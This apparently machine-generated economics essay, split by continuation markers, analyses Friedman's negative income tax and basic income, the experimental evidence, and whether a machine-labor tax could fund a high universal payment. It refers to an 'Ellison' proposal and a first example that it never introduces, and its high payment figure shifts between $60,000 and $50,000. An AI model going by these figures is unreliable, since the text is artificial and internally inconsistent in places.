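In the early 1960s, each American could receive $600 a year, leaving deductions aside, before owing income tax. Someone with $700 paid tax on the extra $100. In *Capitalism and Freedom*, Friedman (1962) proposed paying people with less than $600 a share of the shortfall. At the 50% rate in his example, someone with $500 would receive $50, and someone with no income would receive $300 a year, which is a little over $3,000 in today's prices.

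Friedman considered private charity in many ways the best remedy for poverty, but he thought it fell short in large, impersonal communities. Everyone there benefits when somebody else relieves poverty, so each person is tempted to let others pay. He therefore accepted that government should guarantee everyone a minimum income. He saw no way to set the amount except by asking how much tax most people would be willing to impose on themselves.

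He chose this method mostly for practical reasons. A negative income tax would help people because they were poor, whereas farm price supports help farmers whether they are poor or not. It would pay cash, which recipients could spend as they liked, and unlike a minimum wage, it would not interfere with wages or prices. The tax office could run it, since it already had records of most people's incomes.

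He also expected it to save money. In 1961, American governments spent about $33 billion on Social Security, farm supports, public housing and similar programs. Friedman calculated that the same sum could have paid nearly $6,000 to every household in the poorest tenth, raising their incomes above the national average. Less than half of it would have raised the poorest fifth to the lowest income among the other four-fifths. The comparison overstates the savings, because much of the $33 billion went to retired workers who had paid into Social Security, which was never only for the poor.

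Friedman later suggested guaranteeing a family of four $3,600 a year, in 1978 dollars, again with a 50% rate (Moffitt, 2003, *The Negative Income Tax and the Evolution of U.S. Welfare Policy*). That was a little over half the official poverty line, and would be about $18,000 today.

In 1969 Friedman criticized President Nixon's Family Assistance Plan in testimony to Congress. The plan borrowed from Friedman's negative income tax, but it would have added the new payment to the existing programs, and Friedman wanted the payment to replace them. He worried that a family loses several benefits at once as it earns more. If each extra dollar earned reduces a cash payment by 50 cents and food aid by 30 cents, and payroll tax takes nearly 8 cents, the family keeps about 12 cents.

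### The formula

Under a negative income tax,

payment = guarantee − phase-out rate × earnings

The guarantee is the payment a person with no other income receives. The phase-out rate is how much the payment falls for each extra dollar the person earns. Payments stop at the break-even point, where earnings equal the guarantee divided by the phase-out rate.

With a $15,000 guarantee and a 50% phase-out rate, someone who earns $10,000 loses $5,000 of the guarantee and receives the other $10,000, for a total income of $20,000. Payments end at $30,000 of earnings. With a $60,000 guarantee and the same rate, they end at $120,000. Most American adults earn less than that, so a "high" version would pay most of them.

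| Guarantee | Phase-out rate | Payment to someone earning $10,000 | Payments end at |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 50% | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| $15,000 | 25% | $12,500 | $60,000 |
| $60,000 | 75% | $52,500 | $80,000 |
| $60,000 | 50% | $55,000 | $120,000 |
| $60,000 | 25% | $57,500 | $240,000 |

A government would like a high guarantee to protect people, a low phase-out rate to reward work and a low break-even point to limit the cost, but under the formula it can have only two of the three. In their 1980 book *Free to Choose*, Milton and Rose Friedman chose a low guarantee, below what some families on welfare were then receiving, and admitted that those families would be worse off. Ellison could not choose a low guarantee without breaking his promise.

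Friedman argued for a phase-out mainly because it preserves some reason to work. Most American welfare programs of the time took away a dollar of benefits for every dollar earned, while his scheme lets recipients keep half of each dollar they earn. But the lower rate also extends payments to people who previously received nothing. A worker earning $28,000 would now get $1,000, and might work a little less.

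Moffitt presents simulations for single mothers with a guarantee at the poverty line. If the women respond weakly to money, they work about 4 hours a week less with a 100% phase-out rate than they would with no program, and 1 hour less with a 50% rate. If they respond strongly, they work 7.3 hours less at 100% and 6.5 hours less at 50%. So a negative income tax probably encourages work compared with the old welfare system, though perhaps by very little, and it discourages work compared with no payment.

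### Two separable ideas

The payment formula works with any source of revenue. Friedman assumed an income tax because the country had one, but Congress could fund the same payments with a value-added tax or oil royalties. It could also spend the revenue from a machine-labor tax on schools. Ellison's proposal combines a tax and a payment that a legislature can accept or reject separately, and Friedman's arguments support only the payment.

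They also support it less well than Ellison's citation suggests, because the two ideas conflict. Ellison wants governments to stop taxing work, but a phase-out reduces what a worker gains from earning more, just as a tax does. The unmarried worker on $60,000 from the first example currently keeps about 80 cents of an extra dollar after federal income and payroll taxes. If Congress abolished those taxes and introduced a $60,000 guarantee with a 50% phase-out, the worker's total income would rise from about $50,000 after tax to $90,000, but the worker would keep only 50 cents of each extra dollar.

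The government would also still need to know what everyone earns. Workers would stop paying income tax and go on filing tax returns.

### Comparison with a universal basic income

A universal basic income has no phase-out because it pays everyone the same amount. With matching taxes, though, each person ends up with the same income as under a negative income tax. The table compares a negative income tax (a $15,000 guarantee, a 50% phase-out and a 50% tax on earnings above $30,000) with a $15,000 basic income and a 50% tax on all earnings. The last column shows a basic income with no tax on earnings, as Ellison's plan implies.

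| Earnings | Final income: negative income tax | Final income: basic income, 50% tax on earnings | Final income: basic income, no tax on earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| $10,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $45,000 |
| $60,000 | $45,000 | $45,000 | $75,000 |

Friedman accepted the equivalence. In a remark that Zamora Vargas quotes, he called a basic income "simply another way to introduce a negative income tax", provided that it came with an income tax on every dollar. Under the basic income, the worker on $60,000 gets a $15,000 check and pays $30,000 in tax. Under the negative income tax, the same worker gets no check and pays $15,000. The worker ends up with $45,000 either way, but the government collects and pays out $15,000 more under the basic income.

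The schemes still differ in when the money arrives. Someone who loses a job is already receiving a basic income, but under a negative income tax, officials have to learn about the lost wages before they can adjust the payment. Widerquist (2024), in *The Negative Income Tax Experiments of the 1970s*, counts this among the biggest drawbacks of the negative income tax, because officials struggle to track weekly earnings and applicants struggle to prove that they qualify when they need the money. Monthly payroll reports would help with ordinary employees, but not much with self-employed people.

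Unlike a basic income, a negative income tax can also penalize marriage if the government counts a couple's income together. Take two single people, one who earns $50,000 and one who earns nothing. Under the $15,000 scheme, the first receives nothing and the second receives $15,000. If they marry and share a guarantee of $30,000, the phase-out reduces it by $25,000, so they receive $5,000. The government can avoid this $10,000 penalty by assessing spouses separately, but then it pays the full guarantee to a millionaire's spouse who has no income. A basic income paid to each adult avoids the marriage penalty, but by design it pays the millionaire as well as the spouse.

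To keep his promise not to tax work, Ellison needs the universal basic income in the table's last column rather than Friedman's scheme. A worker earning $60,000 would then end up with $30,000 more than under either of the other designs, and taxes on machines would have to cover the difference.

### When few people earn wages

The cost of a negative income tax approaches that of a basic income as jobs disappear. In a town of 100 workers who each earn $60,000, a basic income of $15,000 would cost $1.5 million a year however many of them kept their jobs. The $15,000 negative income tax would cost nothing while they all had jobs, $450,000 a year if machines replaced 30 of them and they found no other work, and $1.5 million a year if machines replaced everyone.

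This makes the negative income tax well suited to a shift that takes more than a decade. Spending starts low and rises with job losses, without a new vote in Congress each time. Each person's payment also rises as their wage falls, so a negative income tax would ease the layoff trap, which a basic income would not. But a $15,000 guarantee would replace only a quarter of a $60,000 wage. With a $60,000 guarantee, a displaced worker's total income would fall by a third, from $90,000 to $60,000.

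The most successful program resembling a negative income tax is the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up the pay of low-income American workers. In the 1990s it grew into what Moffitt describes as a kind of negative income tax on a larger scale than Friedman imagined. But it pays nothing to people who earn nothing, so it would fail completely in an economy where machines had replaced paid work. Congress could not turn it into Ellison's universal income without removing the requirement to have earnings, which made it popular.

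Basing the formula on earnings also fails when wages are rare, because the rich live on what they own. Friedman's version covered taxable income, which includes interest and dividends, but an investor with $100 million in shares that pay no dividend can report zero income by not selling any. That investor would qualify for the full $60,000. A government could count the rise in the shares' value as income, or refuse payments to people above a certain wealth. Either way, it would have to value everyone's property and would lose the advantage of using existing tax returns.

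### A floor or a high income

Friedman proposed his income floor as a replacement for much of the existing welfare system. A low floor would leave many people worse off. The average retired American worker now receives about $25,000 a year from Social Security, and would lose $10,000 a year if a $15,000 guarantee replaced it, but gain $35,000 if the guarantee were $60,000. A high guarantee would therefore make it much easier to win support for Friedman's simplification, if the money exists. Or-El reports no proposal from Ellison to close any program in return.

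Friedman's main objection to his scheme applies more strongly to Ellison's. He feared that voters would turn help for an unfortunate few into a system in which "a majority imposes taxes for its own benefit on an unwilling minority", and he could suggest no safeguard except the electorate's self-restraint. Recipients would have been a minority under Friedman's $300 guarantee, but Ellison's break-even point of $120,000 would make them most of the voters from the start. The tax would fall, at least nominally, on the owners of machines.

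The objection is somewhat weaker if machines do most of the work. Friedman pictured a working majority that taxed itself to help people who had fallen behind. In Ellison's future, most people would have no wage to tax, so supporting them would require taxing somebody or something else. Friedman's fear is then a reason to limit the payment by a fixed rule rather than to pay nothing.

### The experiments of the 1970s

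The negative income tax was among the first social policies that governments tested in experiments on real families. The GAO, Congress's auditing agency, lists four American experiments between 1968 and 1978, and Canada ran a fifth, called Mincome, in Manitoba. Researchers randomly assigned low-income families either to a negative income tax, usually for three years, or to a control group. The table combines the GAO's dates for the American experiments with figures from Widerquist.

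| Experiment | Years | Sample at the start | Guarantee | Phase-out rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania | 1968–1972 | 1,216 | 50% to 125% of the poverty line | 30% to 70% |
| Rural Iowa and North Carolina | 1969–1973 | 809 | 50% to 100% of the poverty line | 30% to 70% |
| Gary, Indiana | 1971–1974 | 1,799 | 75% to 100% of the poverty line | 40% to 60% |
| Seattle and Denver | 1971–1978 | 4,800 | 75% to 148% of the poverty line | 50% to 80% |
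| Manitoba (Mincome) | 1975–1978 | 1,300 | C$3,800 to C$5,800 a year | 35% to 75% |

The early experiments found modest reductions in work. By one average of the four American experiments, for a guarantee at the poverty line and a 50% phase-out, husbands worked 5% fewer hours than the control group, single mothers 13% fewer and wives 21% fewer. Each reduction equaled two to three weeks of full-time work a year. Hardly anyone stopped working for good, and the reductions came mostly from people taking longer to start a new job after losing one. Some of the experiments also found that children did better at school and that fewer babies were born underweight.

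The first estimates for Mincome were even smaller. Hum and Simpson reported reductions of 1% for husbands, 3% for wives and 17% for single mothers in *Economic Response to a Guaranteed Annual Income*. Supporters of a basic income have quoted these figures ever since.

The earlier findings now look unreliable. Riddell and Riddell (2025), in *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments?*, reexamined the original data on two-parent families. The Canadian government had closed Mincome, the Manitoba experiment, without paying for an analysis, and much of the evidence had stayed on paper. By digitizing those records, Riddell and Riddell enlarged the Manitoba sample by about 65%. They also found that earlier work on the New Jersey experiment had left out roughly half of the households.

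With the fuller data, the negative income tax reduced the share of women in work by 17% to 26% in Manitoba and New Jersey, and women's hours by 32% to 36%. In Denver, both fell by 21% to 22%. Men's work fell by 6% to 10% in Manitoba, Denver and the Pennsylvania part of the New Jersey experiment. The agreement between sites is the most persuasive part of this evidence, since older estimates ranged from no reduction to a reduction of a quarter. The women's figures come from a time when many wives were second earners, and may not apply to couples who depend on both wages.

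The same records show benefits that nobody had previously measured. Manitoba families on the scheme reported being happier and having better marriages, and women in these families were 27% more likely to be satisfied with how the couple divided the housework.

### The dispute over divorce

That finding is hard to reconcile with the program's best-known result, in which researchers on the Seattle–Denver experiment reported that a guaranteed income broke up marriages. The news reached Congress while it was debating President Carter's welfare plan. According to Widerquist, newspapers reduced dozens of technical reports to two claims, that the payments made people work less and that they caused divorce.

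Cain and Wissoker later reanalyzed the data. Some families had received a negative income tax, some job counseling and training, and some both. They found that the negative income tax by itself had no practically or statistically significant effect on marriages. Riddell and Riddell attribute the apparent increase entirely to Seattle, where the families who got payments already differed from the control group, so the random assignment seems to have failed. They found no increase in Denver or Manitoba.

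The original claim has therefore lost most of its support. Widerquist adds that more breakups would not obviously have counted against the payments anyway. The only explanation researchers could think of was that some wives no longer depended on their husbands' money, and it would be strange for a welfare program to protect marriages that last only because one partner can't afford to leave.

The Seattle–Denver families also provide the only evidence on what happens decades later. Price and Song (2016), in *The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance*, matched them with Social Security records after 40 years. Adults who had received payments for three or five years earned an average of $1,800 a year less after the experiment ended. If a few years away from full-time work can lower earnings for decades, short trials understate the effect of a permanent payment. But the faulty assignment in Seattle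 may have affected this estimate.

### Alaska's dividend

Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly every resident, children included, a yearly dividend from its oil fund. In form, this is the closest existing program to Ellison's payment, because it is nearly universal, has no end date, and isn't funded by a tax on wages. It is much smaller, though. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) puts the 2019 dividend at $1,606, or $134 a month.

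In a 2022 study, the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before the dividend. They found no change in the share of people with jobs and an increase of 1.8 percentage points in part-time work. One likely reason is that residents spend the money locally, which creates jobs in shops and restaurants and offsets the work lost when others cut back. A trial with a few hundred participants can't detect this effect. But $134 a month is too little to live on, so the result is weak evidence of what people would do if they could afford to quit.

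### The OpenResearch trial and newer pilots

The best modern evidence comes from a trial by OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman helped to fund. OpenResearch gave 1,000 randomly chosen people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and gave a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. The participants were between 21 and 40, and their household incomes averaged about $29,900, so the $1,000 payment raised household income by 40%. Because the payment did not shrink as recipients earned more, any effect on their work came from having more money and not from a phase-out.

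In the January 2026 revision of the paper, Vivalt and colleagues report that recipients earned about $1,800 a year less than the control group, not counting the payments. Recipients were also 4.1 percentage points less likely to be in the labor market and worked one to two fewer hours a week. Their partners reduced their hours by about as much. For every dollar the program paid, household income from other sources fell by 28 cents. These effects grew over the three years.

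Recipients who were out of work stayed out for 0.8 months longer than the control group's 7.8 months, but they did not find better jobs. The trial found no significant increase in degrees or new businesses. Recipients spent the extra time mainly on leisure. They reported greater well-being than the control group in the first year, but the difference was gone by the second.

The payments weren't a waste. People spent nearly all of the money, mostly on everyday things, and the loss of tax revenue was small. But the trial's results are hard to reconcile with the common claim among campaigners that cash doesn't affect work.

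Studies of smaller payments have often found no such effect. Vivalt and colleagues cite a program in Chelsea, Massachusetts, that paid $400 a month, and another that gave new mothers $333 a month for six years. Neither detectably changed employment. But in Compton, California, payments averaging $450 a month for two years moderately reduced recipients' other income. The amounts and recipients differ too much across these programs to say exactly how large a payment must be to have an effect.

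Local pilots have since multiplied, and Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (2026) counts more than 250 in 40 states and the District of Columbia over the past decade. One of the most recent ended in the fall of 2026 in Brookline, Massachusetts, where 53 residents of public or subsidized housing received $750 a month for a year. *Dozens of Brookline public housing residents got $750 a month* (Mureithi, 2026) reports that everyone who had been behind on rent caught up, and that one participant bought a knitting machine to help start a business. The organizers also provided coaching, and the survey describes participants before and after with no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the cash from the effect of the coaching or from changes that would have happened anyway.

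Atlanta's pilot, which did use a comparison group, paid 300 low-income residents $500 a month. Mureithi (2026) reports in *Can political leadership help move guaranteed income from temporary pilots* that recipients were more than twice as likely as the comparison group to be able to cover an unexpected $400 bill, and that employment did not change. With only 300 recipients, a drop in employment as small as the 4.1 points OpenResearch found would be easy to miss.

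Pilots in the San Francisco Bay Area paid more, roughly $1,300 a month for a year. In Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026), Eli Tan, a reporter who followed some of the recipients, describes "little things that really don't show up anywhere in economic data". They are one reason to value pilots that measure more than hours of work.

Governments elsewhere have kept testing Friedman's design. Riddell and Riddell cite a negative income tax experiment in Barcelona from 2017 to 2019 and a three-year randomized trial that began in Seoul in 2021. They note that researchers who compare the options tend to prefer payments that shrink as income rises, because paying everyone costs far more for the same reduction in poverty.

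### From $1,000 a month to a permanent high income

These trials show that small payments help poor people pay bills and clear debts, and don't cause a mass exit from work. A payment of $1,000 a month reduces work somewhat. Phasing the payment out as income rises very probably reduces work more, especially for second earners.

A payment of $60,000 a year is five times as large as OpenResearch's and twice the average household income of its participants. If households again gave up 28 cents of other income per dollar, they would give up $16,800, more than half of what they had. The true figure could be much higher, because $60,000 a year is enough to replace the income from a job rather than supplement it, as $1,000 a month does. No trial has offered ordinary workers more than their wage and measured how they responded.

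The time limit can distort results in either direction. Someone who knows the money will stop after three years has a reason to keep a job they would otherwise leave. But a negative income tax with a 50% phase-out replaces half the pay people lose by taking time off, so they may take leave during the experiment that they would otherwise have taken later. Researchers in the Seattle and Denver experiment won approval to promise a small group of families payments for 20 years, which could have shown how the time limit affected results, but the government canceled the extension in 1980. One study of the same experiment estimated that recipients needed 2.4 years to adjust fully, longer than many current pilots last.

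Trials also leave out the taxes that would fund a national program. The money comes from a donor or a government budget, so recipients don't pay more for groceries to fund it, as they would under a machine-labor tax in a competitive market. Widerquist argues that a negative income tax is probably the closest a small experiment can get to a national basic income, since its phase-out at least imitates the taxes recipients would face. But the phase-out wouldn't imitate Ellison's tax, which recipients would pay through higher prices.

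A trial with a few hundred recipients also can't change a labor market. If every cleaner in the country could afford to quit, hotels would have to raise wages or buy robots. Widerquist expects higher wages to bring some people back to work, which would make the drop in work smaller than the trials measured. The 1970s samples also consisted mainly of people near the poverty line, who had the most to gain from working less. One simulation estimated that work would fall by 1.6% nationally, compared with 4.5% in the Gary experiment. Both corrections apply to a modest guarantee. With a break-even point of $120,000, the middle class would also be tempted to work less, and cheap robots would limit how much hotels raised wages.

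How much it matters if people work less depends on how far automation has gone. In 2026, a nurse who quits leaves patients without care. If a robot can do the job for $2 an hour, society loases almost nothing when the nurse stays home, and reduced work, the main worry in 50 years of experiments, is no longer a problem. During the decade or more that Ellison expects the shift to take, robots would be able to do some jobs but not others. A payment high enough to let clerks retire comfortably would also let nurses retire, well before robots could replace them.

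For the period after that, the more useful findings concern how people spend their time and how they feel. OpenResearch's findings are not encouraging. Participants had more leisure but did not study more, and their improvement in well-being faded within a year. But they lived among people who worked, and most of them worked too. People who lose a job in that setting can lose status and company as well as pay. In a country where few people had jobs, the same free time might feel quite different, for better or worse.

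A better trial would recruit people from occupations that AI has already shrunk, promise them close to their old wage for at least ten years, and include whole towns so that researchers could observe rents, wages and local business. Paying 1,000 people $60,000 a year for ten years would cost $600 million, compared with $36 million for the group that received $1,000 a month from OpenResearch.

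## Checking whether the money would suffice

Paying every American adult $60,000 a year would cost about $16.2 trillion, almost as much as all American employers now spend on wages and benefits. A legislature would therefore have to set the payment and the tax together, starting from national income.

### What the payment would cost

The United States has about 270 million adults. Its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces in a year, is about $33 trillion, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in fiscal 2025. The table compares a basic payment of $1,000 a month, the amount OpenResearch tested, with a higher one.

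| Yearly payment per adult | Total cost | Share of GDP | Share of federal revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | $3.2 trillion | 10% | 62% |
| $50,000 | $13.5 trillion | 41% | 260% |

Half-size payments for the country's roughly 73 million children would add $1.8 trillion to the cost of the high payment. A negative income tax would cost less at first, because it pays nothing to people above the break-even income.

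These totals overstate the burden somewhat, because much of the money returns to the people who pay the tax. But the government still has to collect it first, and federal, state and local taxes already take roughly a quarter of GDP. Adding 41% of GDP would bring the total to about two-thirds. Denmark, one of the most heavily taxed rich countries, collects about 45%.

Closing existing programs would help a little. Social Security, the largest, costs about $1.6 trillion a year, so replacing it entirely with the high payment would still leave $11.9 trillion unfunded. The government is also already running a deficit, which reached $2 trillion in the first 11 months of fiscal 2026, according to Congressional Budget Office figures reported in *Federal budget deficit hits $2T in first 11 months* (Revell, 2026).

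### What a 30% tax would raise

The largest workable tax base is the wages that machines replace, which can't exceed what employers now pay people. In the third quarter of 2026, wages and benefits were about $16.4 trillion a year, or 49.6% of gross domestic income, which measures the same economy as GDP by adding up what people and companies earn. International Business Times reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers receive less than half of that income.

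The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* uses a different measure, which covers businesses and includes an estimate for the self-employed. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in November that this share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). The decline started two decades before chatbots, so AI can't explain most of it. Profits have grown faster than pay, so the falling share doesn't mean that pay is falling.

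Suppose machines take over 20% of paid work and the government taxes them at 30% of the replaced wage, the same rate as in the layoff-trap example and far above most economists' estimates of the best rate. The revenue is

tax rate × share of paid work done by machines × total pay and benefits

or 30% × 20% × $16.4 trillion, which is about $980 billion a year. Divided among 270 million adults, it comes to about $3,600 each, or $300 a month. That is less than a third of the basic payment and about 7% of the high one.

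The estimate is generous in assuming that every company reports every replaced wage and that none goes back to hiring people to avoid the tax. But it leaves out machine work that nobody was ever paid to do, such as reading a bank's ten million old loan files.

### Subtracting the taxes that disappear

Some of the $980 billion only replaces the taxes on the lost wages. About three-quarters of federal revenue comes from labor, according to a congressional report cited in Global Government Forum's *AI’s displacement of workers necessitates ‘ambitious fiscal innovation’, says US think tank*.

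Three-quarters of $5.2 trillion is $3.9 trillion, or about 24% of total pay and benefits. The revenue figure is a year older than the pay figure, so the true rate is probably slightly higher. The 24% figure is close to the 22% that the Treasury receives from the $60,000 job in the first example.

If the displaced workers don't find other jobs, the government loses about $785 billion, which is 24% of the $3.3 trillion they used to cost their employers. That leaves only $195 billion of the machine-labor tax for payments, or about $720 a year ($60 a month) for each adult.

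A 24% tax on machine labor, the same rate as the old labor tax, would only replace the lost revenue, whether machines do 5% of the work or all of it. Gates's original idea of taxing the robot at the worker's level would therefore protect the existing budget but could not pay for a universal income.

This calculation keeps the taxes on the 80% of work that people still do, but Ellison wants to abolish them, which would cost another $3.1 trillion a year. To replace all $3.9 trillion of labor taxes while machines do a fifth of the work, the government would have to charge 120% of the replaced wage, so a company would save money by hiring the person back. A 30% rate would replace the labor taxes only if machines did 80% of all paid work, and even then nothing would be left for the universal income.

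### RAND's estimate

The average rate also understates the loss if AI replaces well-paid people first. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a study for the research organization RAND (Price and Suresh, 2026), warns that losing high-income office jobs would have an outsize effect on federal revenue.

Under the 2026 rules, an unmarried employee earning $200,000 generates about $36,700 in income tax and $28,700 in payroll taxes, or $65,400 in all. The job costs the employer about $214,300, including the employer's half of the payroll tax. If a machine replaced the employee, a 30% tax on that whole amount would raise $64,300, slightly less than the government would lose, leaving nothing from this job to fund a universal income.

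Price and Suresh model full displacement, in which AI replaces all human labor, and a transitional stage, in which it replaces 10% of the workforce. They also vary whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or sell at cost. They put 84% of federal revenue at risk, the share that came from individual and payroll taxes in 2024. This is an upper limit because it includes the tax investors pay on dividends and capital gains.

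If a tenth of all pay disappeared permanently, the government would lose about $390 billion a year at the 24% average rate, or 7.5% of its revenue, not counting any extra tax it collected on profits.

If monopolists own the AI, most of the lost pay turns into profit, which the government can tax. Price and Suresh calculate that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labor. If all the replaced pay in the 20% example became profit, and companies could deduct the machine-labor tax from it, the existing 21% corporate tax would raise another $480 billion. The government could then pay each adult $2,500 a year instead of $720. This is an upper limit because it assumes that the machines cost nothing to run and that no company moves its profits abroad.

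If AI companies sell at cost, there is hardly any extra profit to tax. Price and Suresh expect many existing companies to lose business to AI services sold at little or no margin, which would also reduce corporate tax receipts.

They recommend planning a universal income or a similar program in case displaced workers don't find new jobs, but say it would need "a robust funding source". They would shift taxes toward companies and particular goods, and consider special taxes or even nationalization if a few firms earn windfall profits.

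### If displaced workers find new jobs

The technology policy group ITIF (2026) considers permanent displacement highly unlikely. It expects most displaced workers to move into new occupations, as they did in earlier waves of technological change, and advises governments not to redesign the tax base for a fall in labor income that may never happen. It also models how far labor's share of income would have to decline before tax revenue fell, since faster growth can make up for a smaller share.

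If everyone displaced by machines finds work at the same pay, the government loses no labor tax revenue and can pay out the full $3,600 per adult. Ellison's tax therefore leaves the most money to pay out when people need it least. Even if displaced workers eventually find similar pay, the transition would be rough. Price and Suresh compare its effect on the budget to that of a recession.

### A higher rate or a wider base

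Raising the rate helps only up to a point. If machines did half of all paid work and the government kept its taxes on the other half, a $12,000 payment would require a rate of about 64% of the replaced wage. If machines did only a fifth, the rate would have to be 123%. A $50,000 payment would require a rate of about 106% even if machines did all the work, assuming an economy of today's size.

No company would replace a worker with a machine if the tax were more than 100% of the worker's wage. The practical limit is lower because the machine also costs money. Kidd's hotel robot costs $2 an hour and the housekeeper costs about $30, so the hotel would save money at any tax below about $28 an hour. If the robot cost $25 an hour, a tax above about $5 would make the housekeeper cheaper.

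A wider base would include the half of national income that doesn't go to workers. If the government taxed all $33 trillion, an extra rate of about 10% would fund the basic payment, and 41% would fund the high one. The first rate is comparable to a European value-added tax and seems feasible, at least economically. But Congress would then be taxing income or consumption in general, and would no longer need to define machine labor.

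One published costing, *Federal Automatic Income Replacement for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes taxing AI companies' revenue at a rate that adjusts as displacement grows. The tax would fund a $40,000 yearly benefit for displaced workers and replace the taxes they used to pay. The paper calculates its rates by assuming that these workers lose all their income.

| Displaced workers | Assumed AI revenue | Required tax rate |
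|---|---|---|
| 12.8 million | $2 trillion | 36% |
| 38.4 million | $4 trillion | 53% |
| 67.2 million | $8 trillion | 47% |

The arithmetic is sound, but the revenue figures are very optimistic. In the first row, AI companies earn about $156,000 for each worker they displace. The average American job costs an employer about $102,000, so employers would be paying about 50% more for the AI than they paid for the worker. That could happen only if AI also did a lot of work that people never did. If AI companies' revenue were $1 trillion, the tax rate would have to be about 72%.

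The plan is also much less ambitious than Ellison's. The benefits in the first row cost just $512 billion because only displaced workers receive them. Split among all adults, the same money would come to about $1,900 each.

### Faster growth

Ellison's strongest argument is economic growth, because he expects machines to produce far more than people do now. The next table shows how much would be left for each adult after 15 years, in today's dollars, if the tax were 30% of the replaced wage. It assumes that the value of all work, by people or machines, grows as fast as the economy, that existing public programs need 2% more money each year, and that the number of adults doesn't change. Negative figures are shortfalls.

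| Yearly growth | Taxes on human work | Machines do 20% | Machines do 50% | Machines do 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Kept | $1,000 | $2,400 | $3,900 |
| 2% | Abolished | −$14,700 | −$7,300 | $0 |
| 4% | Kept | $7,900 | $9,900 | $11,900 |
| 4% | Abolished | −$13,000 | −$3,200 | $6,600 |
| 10% | Kept | $44,200 | $48,800 | $53,300 |
| 10% | Abolished | −$4,400 | $18,400 | $41,200 |

At 4% growth, a government that kept its taxes on wages could just about afford the basic payment once machines did 80% of the work. The high payment would require both growth of around 10% and continued taxes on wages. The economy would be more than four times as large by then, so $50,000 per adult would take about the same share of GDP as $12,000 would today. The $50,000 would buy as much as it does now, but it might not seem high compared with other people's incomes.

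Growth matters much more than the new tax. With 10% growth and a fifth of work automated, taxing machine labor at only the old 24% rate would still raise $41,200 of the $44,200.

China's economy grew by about 10% a year for three decades, but it was catching up with richer countries. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.3% in the third, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). One good quarter is weak evidence of how fast it will grow over the next 15 years. AI could produce unprecedented growth, but a law that promised $50,000 now would depend on that growth happening.

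The table probably also makes the plan look more affordable than it would be, because voters would be unlikely to accept schools and pensions that improved by 2% a year in an economy that grew by 10%. New Social Security benefits already rise with average wages.

Forecasts based on the existing tax system are much lower. In *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, Iselin and Nunn (2026) estimate for the Yale Budget Lab that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion, or 3.3%, to federal revenue in 2030. That would be $800 a year for each adult. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) puts the projected 2030 deficit at about ten times the added revenue. The revenue estimate assumes that the economy grows 3.3% a year and that labor's share of income falls. The falling labor share limits the gain because capital income is generally taxed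 less.

Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), writing for the Brookings Institution, find that a once-in-a-generation jump in productivity could reduce deficits by about 5 percentage points of GDP by 2036. However, longer lives could raise spending on the elderly, displaced workers could need support, and interest rates could rise. Such effects might cancel more than half of the improvement. Five percent of today's GDP is $1.65 trillion, less than the current deficit, so even the full gain would leave nothing for a universal income unless the government kept borrowing.

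### Whether falling prices close the gap

Ellison answers that people will need less money because robots will make things cheaper. Musk goes further, predicting that AI and robots will produce so much by 2036 that money will become irrelevant, and that falling prices, not inflation, will be the main economic problem (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*). Khosla replied that this would happen "only if the politics permits this great abundance."

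Consumer prices were still rising in the third quarter of 2026, at an annual rate of 2.1% by the Bureau of Economic Analysis' measure. That doesn't refute a forecast that prices will fall in the 2030s, but any payment that starts soon has to cover today's prices.

Prices should fall furthest where wages make up most of the cost and machines can do nearly all the work, as in legal paperwork, accounting, bricklaying and perhaps surgery. Energy and raw material prices should fall less, though robots could make it cheaper to mine and to build power plants. Some people will pay extra for a human teacher or musician because the person is part of what they are buying.

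Land is the hardest case because Ellison's 80% saving applies to the cost of building a house, not to the lot under it. If the building costs $500,000 and the lot $300,000, free robot labor would lower the total from $800,000 to $400,000, a saving of half. For the same building on a $1.5 million lot in an expensive city, the saving would be 20%. Lot prices might also rise, because buyers who spend less on construction can bid more for land. Robots could make land less scarce by building taller towers or faster transport to cheaper places, if local planning rules allow it.

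An adult who spends $50,000 a year might spend $30,000 on things that machines could make and $20,000 on land, energy and everything else. If the first group becomes 80% cheaper and the second stays the same price, the same purchases cost $26,000. Paying that to every adult would cost $7 trillion a year, about half of the original $13.5 trillion but still more than the federal government now collects. If people use the money they save to bid up the prices of land and other scarce things by half, the same purchases cost $36,000, and the total is $9.7 trillion.

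Price and Suresh warn that lower prices could also reduce the government's revenue, even if the country produced as much as before, because taxes are a percentage of dollar amounts. Many of the government's obligations would not fall with revenue. Under current law, for example, Social Security benefits don't fall when prices do. Fortune (2026) puts the national debt at $39 trillion, about 118% of GDP. If prices fell by 48%, as in the $26,000 example, and output stayed the same, that debt would be 227% of GDP.

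The Federal Reserve would probably try to prevent this by keeping interest rates low or creating money. If it succeeded, average prices would keep rising slowly. Robot-made goods would become cheaper only relative to land and other scarce things, whose dollar prices would rise. The same debt would be easier to carry, but the government could not justify cutting the dollar amount of the universal income on the grounds that life had become cheaper.

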